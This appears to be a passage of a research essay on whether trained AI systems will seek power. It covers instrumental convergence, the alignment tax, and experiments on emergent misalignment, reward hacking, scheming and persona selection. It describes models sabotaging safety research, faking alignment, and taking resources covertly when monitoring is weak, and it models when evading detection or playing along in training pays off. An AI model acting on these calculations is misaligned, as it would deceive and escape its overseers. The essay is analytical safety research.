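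Weighting plans by length affects which kind is more likely. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a plan's chance of coming up. If a harmless plan and a harmful plan would both work, but the harmless one is ten digits longer because it has to work around people, the harmful one is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. But seizing resources takes instructions too, and if they make the harmful plan ten digits longer than the harmless one, the odds reverse. Bensinger doesn't try to count the digits, so his claim rests on a judgment that harming people is usually the easier way to succeed.

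He also has to connect random plans to real AI systems. He argues that current methods will produce something more like a randomly drawn plan than like the plans of a civilization of people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He says people trust ambitious plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, which share much complicated machinery that AI lacks. He doesn't think training on human writing supplies this machinery, since a system can model humans without being like one, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

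One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that training favors simple networks, so a random draw should at least be limited to simple networks that do well. The network that learned to add gives a similar reason for doubt. A random draw of functions left the unseen sums to chance and predicted the network's answers very badly. Bensinger's draw similarly fixes only whether the plan succeeds and leaves its effects on people to chance.

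### The cost of a safe plan

Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems based on counting reward functions, replied to this argument in January 2026 in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (Turner, 2026). He points out that Bensinger's claim is about most plans that achieve one hard goal, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Turner calls Bensinger's claim "success-conditioned convergence".

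Turner argues that this claim still needs an assumption about the AI's "psychology", by which he means anything that affects how it decides what to do next. The world determines which plans are possible and how well each would work, but not which one the AI chooses. For example, someone in a hallway with apples behind one door and bananas behind another may have time to reach only one, whatever they want, but that limit doesn't determine which door they open.

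People who say that the danger is in the task are assuming that the AI will choose the plan with the best chance of success. An AI could instead choose the best of the safe plans. Turner calls the difference in their chances the alignment tax:

alignment tax = best chance of success with any plan − best chance of success with a safe plan

If the best plan overall has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70% chance, the tax is 20 percentage points. The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether the AI accepts it depends on the AI. An AI that cares only about success will take the dangerous plan, while one that cares enough about people will take the safe plan and fail more often.

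In two extreme cases, we hardly need to know how much performance the AI would give up to act safely. Some tasks can't be done safely at all (Turner's example is torturing everyone forever), so any AI that attempts one is dangerous. Other tasks can be done just as well safely, so an AI would choose a dangerous plan only if something other than success attracted it to one. Bensinger's example falls between these extremes, with a safe plan that gives up 20 points. If there is a 70% chance that training produces an AI willing to give up that much, the chance of a dangerous plan is 30%. A better safe plan that gave up only 2 points would lower that chance even if the AI's goals stayed the same.

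The tax also depends on how capable the AI is. If people can easily stop it, a plan that involves fighting them will probably fail, so the safe plan is also the best one and the tax is zero. The tax may become large only once the AI has a real chance of winning.

Companies may prefer AI systems that don't sacrifice performance for safety, since those succeed more often. Turner notes that this is an argument about economic competition. It may well be right, but it gives a reason to expect a certain kind of AI, and Bensinger's argument was supposed to work without such a reason.

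### Gas in two containers

A commenter on Turner's essay accepted that an AI's behavior depends on what sort of AI it is, but thought that this didn't answer Bensinger. The commenter imagined two equal containers of gas connected by an open sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door quickly enough to let them through in only one direction. But the commenter thought the best simple explanation of the failure was still that very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven.

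Such an explanation can be very strong. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, 100 particles will be split more unevenly than 55 to 45 about 27% of the time. With 10,000 particles, a split that uneven happens less than once in 10^22 tries.

The commenter claimed only that AI might be like the gas, and that Turner couldn't rule this out just by showing that a safer way of choosing plans was possible. Turner replied that even if most programs that produce brain emulation would kill everyone, it would be wrong to blame the set of programs rather than the way people generate them. He added that how much the AI's psychology matters depends on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter thought that blaming the set could still be a fair first explanation, and that the discussion hadn't settled whether AI resembles the gas.

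The commenter is right that a count can explain a result without describing every step that led to it. But the count works for gas because the particles' motion mixes them thoroughly and the person at the door doesn't sort them. Developers sort AI systems by training away the bad behavior they can see. The analogy is therefore most worrying for harms that developers can't see or safely rehearse, which may include the worst ones.

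The argument about plans removes some uncertainty. We no longer need to know why an AI is trying to invent brain emulation, since systems with very different final goals would face the same choice between safe and dangerous plans. But we still need to know how much success each system would give up to avoid harming people, and that depends on its goals. Turner allows that a weaker claim about training might hold: training hard for success will by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans.

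### When training rewards gaining resources

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe how training could produce power-seeking more directly. They imagine a large model that first learns to predict text and other data, then practices a wide range of computer tasks while human feedback determines its reward. They expect it to learn the goals that are most consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so one of those goals may be acquiring resources. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a desire for social approval because approval was correlated with having descendants.

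Omohundro's chess robot wants resources only because they help it play chess. The system that Ngo and colleagues describe might want them for their own sake, like the agent that came to value keys as well as chests. They say it is no coincidence that the same things appear on lists of instrumental goals, because whatever helps with many training tasks will probably help with many aims later. The argument has four steps:

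1. On many training tasks, the system earns more reward if it gains money, computing power or access, or if it avoids interruption.
2. Training strengthens the behavior that earned the reward.
3. The system learns a general tendency to gain resources or avoid interruption, and not just a separate trick for each task.
4. The tendency carries over to the wider world and is strong enough to override the system's other goals.

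The first step is plausible for money and computing power, but less plausible for avoiding interruption. Training can teach a system to avoid interruption only if people sometimes try to interrupt it and it can affect whether they succeed. If nobody ever tries to interrupt the system during a coding exercise, that exercise can't teach it to avoid interruption.

In the third step, gaining resources competes with other goals. Suppose a system trains on 1,000 tasks and extra resources raise its reward on 800 of them. Wanting to produce good payroll software would help on only a few, so training reinforces gaining resources much more consistently. But if the rewards are accurate, following instructions helps on all 1,000, and aiming for a high score helps on all of them even if the rewards are wrong. By Ngo and colleagues' rule, training should favor both of these goals over gaining resources.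 They point out that a system can learn several goals at once, so the goal of gaining resources might survive alongside the other two.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other rivals, including systems that want reward, want training to reinforce each of their actions, or want people to deploy them. These goals are simple, generalize well across training tasks, and don't require extra reasoning about how to gain power. A system that wanted to be deployed might still seek power to stay in use, but predicting that requires the ordinary argument about what would help it achieve its goal.

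### From training tasks to the wider world

The fourth step requires a tendency learned on limited tasks to apply on a much larger scale. Ngo and colleagues give some reasons to expect this. OpenAI trained its model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. People who grow up wanting the approval of those around them may later seek it from millions of strangers. A goal without limits can also be simpler to represent than one with limits, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English".

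These examples show that goals can broaden, but not that they tend to broaden toward gaining resources. InstructGPT's obedience broadened, which is what its developers would want. A system that learned to request computing power for its tasks could have learned either to get what each task needs or to get as much as it can. If more computing power always raised its reward, the training data fit both goals.

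Thorstad argues that misgeneralization becomes rarer as systems train in a broader range of environments. Ngo and colleagues agree that more variety would remove many of the accidental correlations behind it. Adding variety works well for the keys, since developers can add levels where collecting spare keys is pointless. It works less well for resources, because they are useful in so many ordinary tasks that adding more such tasks may strengthen the tendency to acquire them. Developers would need to include tasks where taking more than necessary lowers the reward.

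The obvious way to do that is to penalize the system whenever it takes too much. Ngo and colleagues warn that this may teach it to take resources discreetly, because people will still reward the useful results. Suppose taking extra computing power without permission adds 2 to the system's reward and getting caught costs it 10. The average gain is then

2 − 10q

where q is the chance of getting caught. On a closely watched server where q is 90%, the system loses 7 on average, so training discourages the behavior. On a server where q is 5%, it gains 1.5, and training encourages it.

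The result changes if the system can't tell the servers apart. If it spends half its time on each, its average chance of getting caught is 47.5% and taking the extra computing power loses it 2.75 on average, so it should learn not to take it on either server. A penalty of 50 would also make taking it a net loss on both servers, even for a system that could tell them apart. But no penalty works where the chance of getting caught is zero. Penalties can remove the tendency or teach the system to hide it, depending on how well people monitor it and how much it knows about the monitoring.

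### Jobs that last for months

Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic applies the argument to longer jobs in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He considers most current models fairly well aligned, but he worries about training AI on long tasks such as running a business, because they directly reward gaining resources and influence. He thinks enough of this training would produce agents that consistently pursue long-term goals, and that most of these agents would pretend to share their developers' goals so that training didn't change their own. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. In late 2025 he still considered it the most concerning route to misalignment, though he said developers had hardly begun such training.

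Only the first part of this argument is about the task. Hubinger's claim that most agents with long-term goals would pretend still depends on the distribution of goals. An agent whose long-term goal included being honest with its developers, for example, would have a reason not to pretend.

Researchers have since built tasks of roughly this length. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested agents on running a simulated startup for 500 days, and the models struggled to combine long-term planning with adapting to change. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, trained an open model using records from a simulated wholesale business. On a business it hadn't seen, the trained model more consistently kept commitments that protect customers and had fewer quarters with severe losses, but it was uncertain whether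 profits improved. They weren't studying power-seeking, but their result suggests that training on long business tasks can also strengthen restraint.

### Testing the steps

Recent experiments support some of the steps separately. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models in four environments with hidden loopholes, including ones that let a model tamper with its reward or grade its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This supports the second step, that training strengthens whatever earns reward, including behavior its designers didn't want.

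Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, provide some evidence for the third. They trained a model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any one round by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Its opponent was cooperative, so the model learned to betray. It then behaved more selfishly in other tests, such as the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split money with another. A narrow reward can evidently change behavior on other tasks, but keeping more money in a laboratory game is very different from seeking power in the world.

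The most direct test so far suggests the opposite. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one version of the open model OLMo-3 through its later training. At 16 stages they gave it the same 76 prompts on subjects such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behavior. Another model judged whether each answer showed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

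After the model had learned to imitate good examples, 19 of its 76 answers showed such reasoning. The number rose to 29 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. It peaked at 35 early in reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable solutions, then fell to 9 by the end. For a larger version of the model, the researchers compared only the first and last stages, and the number fell from 27 to 17.

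The peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that stage. They agreed on 88% at the end, so the final decline is more reliable. That decline counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning that makes a model more capable will also make it express more interest in power. But Alparslan and colleagues point out that math and coding problems give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. The argument starts from that incentive, so the experiment hardly tests the rest of it. They also measured only what the model wrote, and a model might write less about power without having changed its goals.

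The argument from training still depends on the distribution over goals, since a learned desire for resources would itself be one of the system's goals. But it gives a reason to put more probability on such goals, and developers can check part of that reason by examining the tasks they use in training. They still have to assume that the desire will extend beyond those tasks. It would have to extend far beyond them to lead to catastrophe, because a system that learned to keep a healthy bank balance need not want control of the world.

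Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on sets of tasks that differ only in whether extra resources raise the reward. They could then give both copies an unfamiliar job, with more money and computing power available than the job requires, and compare how much each copy takes.

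## What experiments show about the goals training instills

No theorem gives the distribution of goals that training instills, so a forecaster has to look at what training does to real systems. The resulting goals could be close to what the developers intended, wrong in a systematic way that someone might have predicted, or almost random, which is the assumption behind the counting arguments.

The goal misgeneralization experiments of 2022 found systematic errors. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level because doing so had always led to reward in training, whereas an agent with a randomly drawn goal would have headed nowhere in particular. But the CoinRun agent learned from only one game. A language model is trained on a large share of what people have written before developers start to shape its behavior, so it could go wrong in many more ways.

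### From insecure code to malice

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

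Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect from bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers or subtly wrong ones. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

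Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. The model became misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

If the errors were random, training on different datasets should change a model in different ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of one model, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On questions outside those subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each version favored the medical version's misaligned answers over harmless ones more than the original model did. All three versions had shifted toward the misaligned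 answer in nine of ten held-out pairs. Training on bad financial advice had therefore made the model more inclined to give the answers that training on bad medical advice produces.

The datasets don't all have the same effect, though. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues studied such differences by fine-tuning eight open models on thirteen datasets and testing eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

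change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives 50% of the time before fine-tuning and 70% afterward, the change is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Averaged over behaviors and datasets, the change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, though Qwen's figure may be low because the fine-tuning method works poorly on its unusual design. Deception changed more than any other behavior in nine of the thirteen datasets. Even when two fine-tuned models scored identically on the short questionnaire that most studies use, at least one behavior usually differed by more than 0.2.

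Power-seeking isn't among the eight behaviors. Wang and colleagues' definition of misalignment includes an intent to control humans but not a mere desire for more power. These studies give good evidence that errors have a pattern, but they hardly measure whether that pattern includes power-seeking, which matters most here.

The measured rates of misalignment are also unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending partly on which AI model did the judging. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless material, and about 5% of its coherent answers came out misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. These results are good reasons not to use any particular percentage in a forecast, but they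 cast less doubt on the finding that different kinds of bad data push models in similar directions.

Diluting harmful training data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, and the models looked well behaved on the standard questions. But even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture, the models gave misaligned answers when asked to respond in a format that resembled code.

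### When cheating spreads

In those experiments, researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied one way similar errors could arise unintentionally. They trained models on programming tasks with loopholes that allowed reward hacking, which means earning the reward without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' values, as Jose and Stastny (2026) describe in *Shallow Beliefs*.

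MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could prevent most of the broader misalignment by presenting cheating as acceptable in the training instructions. The models still cheated, and cheating earned the same reward, but the instructions changed what cheating implied about the model.

Jose and Stastny replicated both results on the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored higher on an average of ten measures of misalignment, while those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. One measure tested whether the model would frame a human colleague to gain influence, but the higher average doesn't show that this behavior increased.

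Other results are more mixed. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on their main misalignment measure, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In another replication that Jose and Stastny cite, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving permission.

Regular errors can also be hard to predict. Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny tried to improve its attitude to cheating by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged, so the method seemed to have worked. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25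 to 0.36 for the others.

### Characters learned from human writing

One explanation for these results is that a language model learns to imitate people before it learns to be an assistant. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict the next piece of text in books, articles and online conversations. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* points out that predicting such text well requires generating realistic conversations and stories with believable characters. On this view, later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, or "personas", instead of building a new goal from scratch.

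An invented example shows how training on a little bad code could have a large effect. Suppose the model starts out treating the assistant as 99% likely to be well-meaning and 1% likely to be malicious. A well-meaning assistant would slip a hidden flaw into someone's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice rises to 34%, and after two it is 96%. The model would then also take on the malicious character's traits that have nothing to do with code. Training has a similar effect because it strengthens whatever makes the training answers more likely, though it doesn't literally do this calculation.

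The example also explains why permission helps. If a teacher asks for flawed code to show a class, a well-meaning assistant will supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. Betley and colleagues had trained models on insecure code requested for educational purposes and found no emergent misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that these models, too, can misbehave when a question resembles the training data.

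The models' internal activity provides evidence for the explanation. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million components and looked for those that affected misalignment. The component with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar components in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They searched a million web documents for text that activates those components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

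Two further findings suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out something already there. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment with just 120 examples of secure code. It would be surprising for so few examples to work if fine-tuning had built a new set of goals, but less so if it had only switched the model to a different character.

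Models can learn good characters as well as bad ones from pretraining. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives, though it acknowledges that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. Even so, this early learning is a reason to consider ordinary human motives far more probable than they would be if goals were drawn uniformly from all possible goals.

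The characters that models adopt after fine-tuning aren't always coherent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets of bad advice or insecure code, then asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice picked the well-behaved description every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. If training had simply selected a villainous character, all six versions should have picked the misaligned description.

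### Asking models what they prefer

Some researchers have tried to measure models' values by asking about them directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single scale of values could explain the choices. Larger models' choices fit such a scale better, and the scales of more capable models were more alike. The scales included some values no developer would have chosen, such as ranking an AI's welfare above that of some people.

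At face value, this is evidence that different companies' models share regular errors. But consistent answers are at most weak evidence of what a system will pursue, because a model that must choose between two outcomes will answer even if it has no preference, and a model imitating a typical writer could answer consistently without having goals of its own. Gupta and colleagues criticize this kind of research more broadly, arguing that what models write often depends on cues in the question and on what training rewarded rather than on stable convictions. Weckauff and colleagues' results add to the doubt, since half of their models described themselves as well behaved while giving harmful answers.

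### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the character view central to his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the idea that AI systems will simply do what people ask, because developers have already seen models deceive, cheat and scheme. But he also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power.

Amodei criticizes an argument that resembles one by Ngo and colleagues, in which training on many tasks teaches a system a general tendency to seek power. He says its proponents mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about these systems are wrong, especially stories about how training will generalize.

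Amodei also thinks the argument hides assumptions, most importantly that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal and judge every action only by how well it serves that goal. He thinks Anthropic's research suggests that models are psychologically much more complicated, with many humanlike motives from pretraining. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, not just what result to achieve, so the model doesn't have to work out its own methods and settle on seizing power. In a footnote, he mentions further hidden assumptions without listing them, and says they should make people less worried about this particular story but more worried about behavior nobody has foreseen.

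His own account of the danger starts from the strange behaviors that developers already see. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and more capable models will be able to do more damage. He suggests several ways this could happen:

- A model has read many stories about AI rebelling against humanity, and comes to expect the same of itself.
- It takes a moral idea to an extreme, and decides that people deserve to die because they eat animals.
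- It concludes that it is in a video game that it can win only by eliminating all the other players.
- It develops a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a person.

Amodei says that "none of these are power-seeking, exactly". But he adds that a model could pick up a power-hungry character from fiction, like someone who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's aims. Such a model would seek power for its own sake, so predicting that it would seek power wouldn't depend on power being useful for its other goals.

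Amodei's main example is Anthropic's research on cheating. The company's model, Claude, was told not to cheat but learned to do so anyway. By his account, it decided that it must be a "bad person" and began to act like one. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating would help the researchers. Critics say that experiments like this trap a model into behaving badly. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that this one appeared in Anthropic's real training environments.

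Amodei's account fits the experiments better than a uniform draw does, but it doesn't provide a goal distribution either. He says we don't need a specific story because so many things could go wrong. This resembles Carlsmith's hazy counting argument and has the same weakness, since we can't infer from a long list of possible failures how often training will produce one. But Amodei claims less than the pessimists do. He says only that the risk is real and measurable, and he denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is even probable.

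### What his critics said

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called Amodei's description of the pessimists' view a straw man. He argued that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, whether an AI has one simple goal or many complicated ones. He quoted Yudkowsky's reply that writers talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to explain. According to Yudkowsky, an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way.

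Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals an AI has doesn't matter in itself, but their content matters a great deal. Wanting staples as well as paperclips gives an AI more reason to take over, but caring about people can outweigh both desires, just as it keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank. Humanlike motives from pretraining are more likely to include concern for people than motives drawn at random, so Amodei's point about psychology is relevant even if he described his opponents unfairly.

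Mowshowitz also argued that an AI wouldn't need to judge actions only by their results in order to value power. A system that aimed to be virtuous or to follow rules would still see that gaining power was good, though the rule-following system might pursue it only within its rules. That concession is important because someone who earns money honestly is also gaining power within the rules, and nobody fears that this will permanently disempower humanity.

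Mowshowitz's strongest reply is that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limited abilities, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will "get over it" and act more or less optimally, as people do when they master a narrow field. If so, we may learn little from experiments on current models about the systems that matter most. But an AI can become better at achieving its goals without giving up the goals that restrain power-seeking, just as a chess player can get closer to optimal play without caring any less about friends. Mowshowitz needs a reason to expect that a more capable AI would lose its scruples as well as make fewer mistakes.

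Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Amodei reverses the burden of proof by asking for definitive proof of disaster when developers should have to show that their systems are safe. That may be the right rule for deciding what to build, but it doesn't make power-seeking more likely.

### Predicting motives from what training selects

Amodei's list gives no way to tell which bad motives are most likely. Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) tries to provide one. Its central idea is that a motive gains influence over a system when it leads to behavior that makes training strengthen that motive. For example, a system that wants high reward will do whatever earns reward, so training will strengthen that desire.

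Mallen finds that schemers do just as well by this standard as systems that want the reward itself. A system with several narrower motives can also earn full reward if each motive covers a different kind of task. A system with the motives its developers intended does worse whenever the reward is flawed, because an honest system passes up rewards it could get only by cheating.

Selection alone therefore doesn't determine which motive will win, so Mallen combines it with a starting probability for each, much as in the example of the malicious assistant. Suppose the intended motives start at 89%, reward-seeking at 10% and scheming at 1%. If flaws in the reward halve the weight of the intended motives five times and leave the other two unchanged, the probabilities become about 20%, 73% and 7%. Reward-seeking is still ten times as likely as scheming because both earn full reward, so selection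 doesn't favor one over the other.

Mallen points out that the tests developers run before release also select among a model's possible motives. Developers can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful and see whether it acts harmfully to get the reward. Tests that remove one bad motive can make another more likely if they can't detect the second. Suppose such tests cut the weight of reward-seeking by a factor of ten, but schemers recognize the tests and pass them. The chance of the intended motives then rises to about 58%, while the chance of scheming triples to about 21%.

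Mallen's analysis gives less support to the idea that training instills a desire for resources. Wanting to gather resources for programming tasks isn't enough to earn full reward, because the system also has to use them to finish the task. Training could strongly favor a desire for long-term power, since a system that had it would want to stay in use. But training would also favor any other long-term goal that calls for the same good behavior, and the relative chances of these goals depend on how likely each was to begin with.

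Selection has also been weaker in practice than the theory might suggest. Many current models finish training without trying some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, so they stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. Mallen expects pretraining to matter less as developers train systems harder with rewards. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the theory omits an important possibility, that a capable AI might think about its own goals and change them.

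### Correlated errors and the chance of power-seeking

These experiments are strong evidence against a uniform distribution over goals. Training a model on bad financial advice pushes it toward similar answers as training it on bad medical advice, and training on the same cheating has different effects depending on whether the cheating implies bad character. We would expect neither result if training picked uniformly at random from the goals that fit the training data.

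Patterned errors may be more or less likely than random ones to involve seeking power, depending on the pattern. Random goals about the wider world are dangerous because almost none of them include any concern for people. Most characters in human writing have such concern, and many of the bad ones are merely careless, sarcastic or cruel. But stories about villains often involve domination, and a system that took on such a character might seek power even when power did little to help it achieve anything else.

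Some invented figures show how these considerations combine. Suppose training puts 90% of the probability on characters close to the intended assistant, 9% on harmful characters from human writing and 1% on arbitrary goals. If these seek power 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, the total is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 4.5%

If every goal were arbitrary, the chance of power-seeking would be 90%. On these assumptions, patterned errors make power-seeking much less likely than random errors would, but the harmful characters account for more than half of the remaining chance. Nobody has good measurements of how often these characters appear in ordinary training or how often they seek power.

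Amodei warns that many AI systems could fail together because companies train them in similar ways, perhaps from only a few underlying models. Suppose a thousand systems each have a 1% chance of seeking power. If they fail independently, about ten will probably do so, and the others can help stop them. If they all share the same flaw or all lack it, there is a 99% chance that none will seek power and a 1% chance that all thousand will.

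The average number of power-seekers is ten in both cases, so this kind of correlation doesn't change the chance that any particular system seeks power. It makes an attempt to gain power much less likely to happen at all, but any attempt is more likely to end in catastrophe because there are far fewer well-behaved systems to resist it. Correlation also makes testing more valuable, because a flaw that developers find in one copy is present in all of them. That advantage disappears if the shared flaw includes behaving well whenever a system suspects it is being tested.

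## Which goals give a reason to seek power

Even if we knew which goals training had given an AI, we would still have to work out whether those goals gave it enough reason to seek power. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists the conditions for an AI to go "rogue", meaning that it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended. The AI has to make plans, stick to them long enough to carry them out, and understand the world well enough to consider taking power. It also has to care about the results of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Finally, it needs an incentive, meaning that its best plan for taking power has to beat its best alternative once it counts everything it cares about.

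Carlsmith expects the conditions on agency and motivation to hold more or less by default, because companies are trying to build AI that can run a business or complete a week-long project. He is less sure about incentives, and thinks writers on instrumental convergence, including himself, have often been too vague about them. Showing that an AI would have some reason to seek power isn't enough, since it might have stronger reasons not to.

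The condition on motivation rules out some goals. An AI that cared only about answering each question honestly, and not about what happened afterward, would have no use for power. But Carlsmith requires only that some part of the AI's motivation be about outcomes, and an AI that carries out projects in the world would probably meet that requirement.

### How long power takes to pay off

Suppose an AI has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes. As Carlsmith points out, hacking into more computers might help in principle, but there may not be time.

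A simple calculation shows how much patience power-seeking requires. An agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step forever by carrying on as it is. Alternatively, it can spend T steps gaining power, earn nothing during that time, and then earn k per step forever. With a discount factor of γ, the two totals are

carrying on: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

seeking power: k × (γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …) = k × γ^T/(1 − γ)

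Seeking power therefore pays only if k × γ^T is greater than 1.

If power makes each reward five times as large and takes 10 steps to gain, the discount factor γ has to be above 0.851. If it takes 100 steps, γ has to be above 0.984, which means that a reward 43 steps away still counts for about half as much as one now. Making the rewards larger lowers the threshold only slowly. Even if power made each reward 1,000 times as large, γ would have to be above 0.933 with a delay of 100 steps.

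A more capable agent may gain power faster, so the same impatience protects people less. With γ at 0.95 and k at 5, power is worth 3% of what the agent would give up for it if it takes 100 steps to gain, and 300% if it takes 10.

A fixed deadline gives firmer protection against power-seeking. Suppose an agent cares equally about the next N steps and not at all about anything later. Seeking power is then worthwhile only if k × (N − T) is greater than N. If k is 5 and T is 10, N must be at least 13. If the agent's concern ends before it could gain power, seeking power isn't worthwhile however large k is.

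The wait can also change the agent's goal, and a schemer's plan works only if its goal survives training. Carlsmith compares the schemer to an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce good stacking. By the end, the altruist may love bricks and no longer care about charity.

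If an agent thinks its goal has only a 50% chance of surviving a 100-step wait, a prize five times as large as the reward it gives up is worth only two and a half times as much in expectation, and the value of γ above which waiting is better rises from 0.984 to 0.991. Carlsmith adds that playing along may still be the agent's best option, because open resistance might lead training to change its goal even more.

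### Training for short-term goals

If short-term goals give so little reason to seek power, developers could try to train for them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that still produces useful long-term behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of the rewards that come later, so a system can learn to set up future rewards in ways its overseers don't understand. MONA uses only the reward for the current action, equivalent to setting γ to 0, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can therefore learn to take steps toward a distant result, but only steps that look sensible to the overseer.

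In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, so its reward was high but its code was poor. With MONA, its reward was lower, but its code did much better on a separate set of good tests. This task had only two steps, and the only longer tasks were in a simple grid world, so the results are weak evidence about plans that take months.

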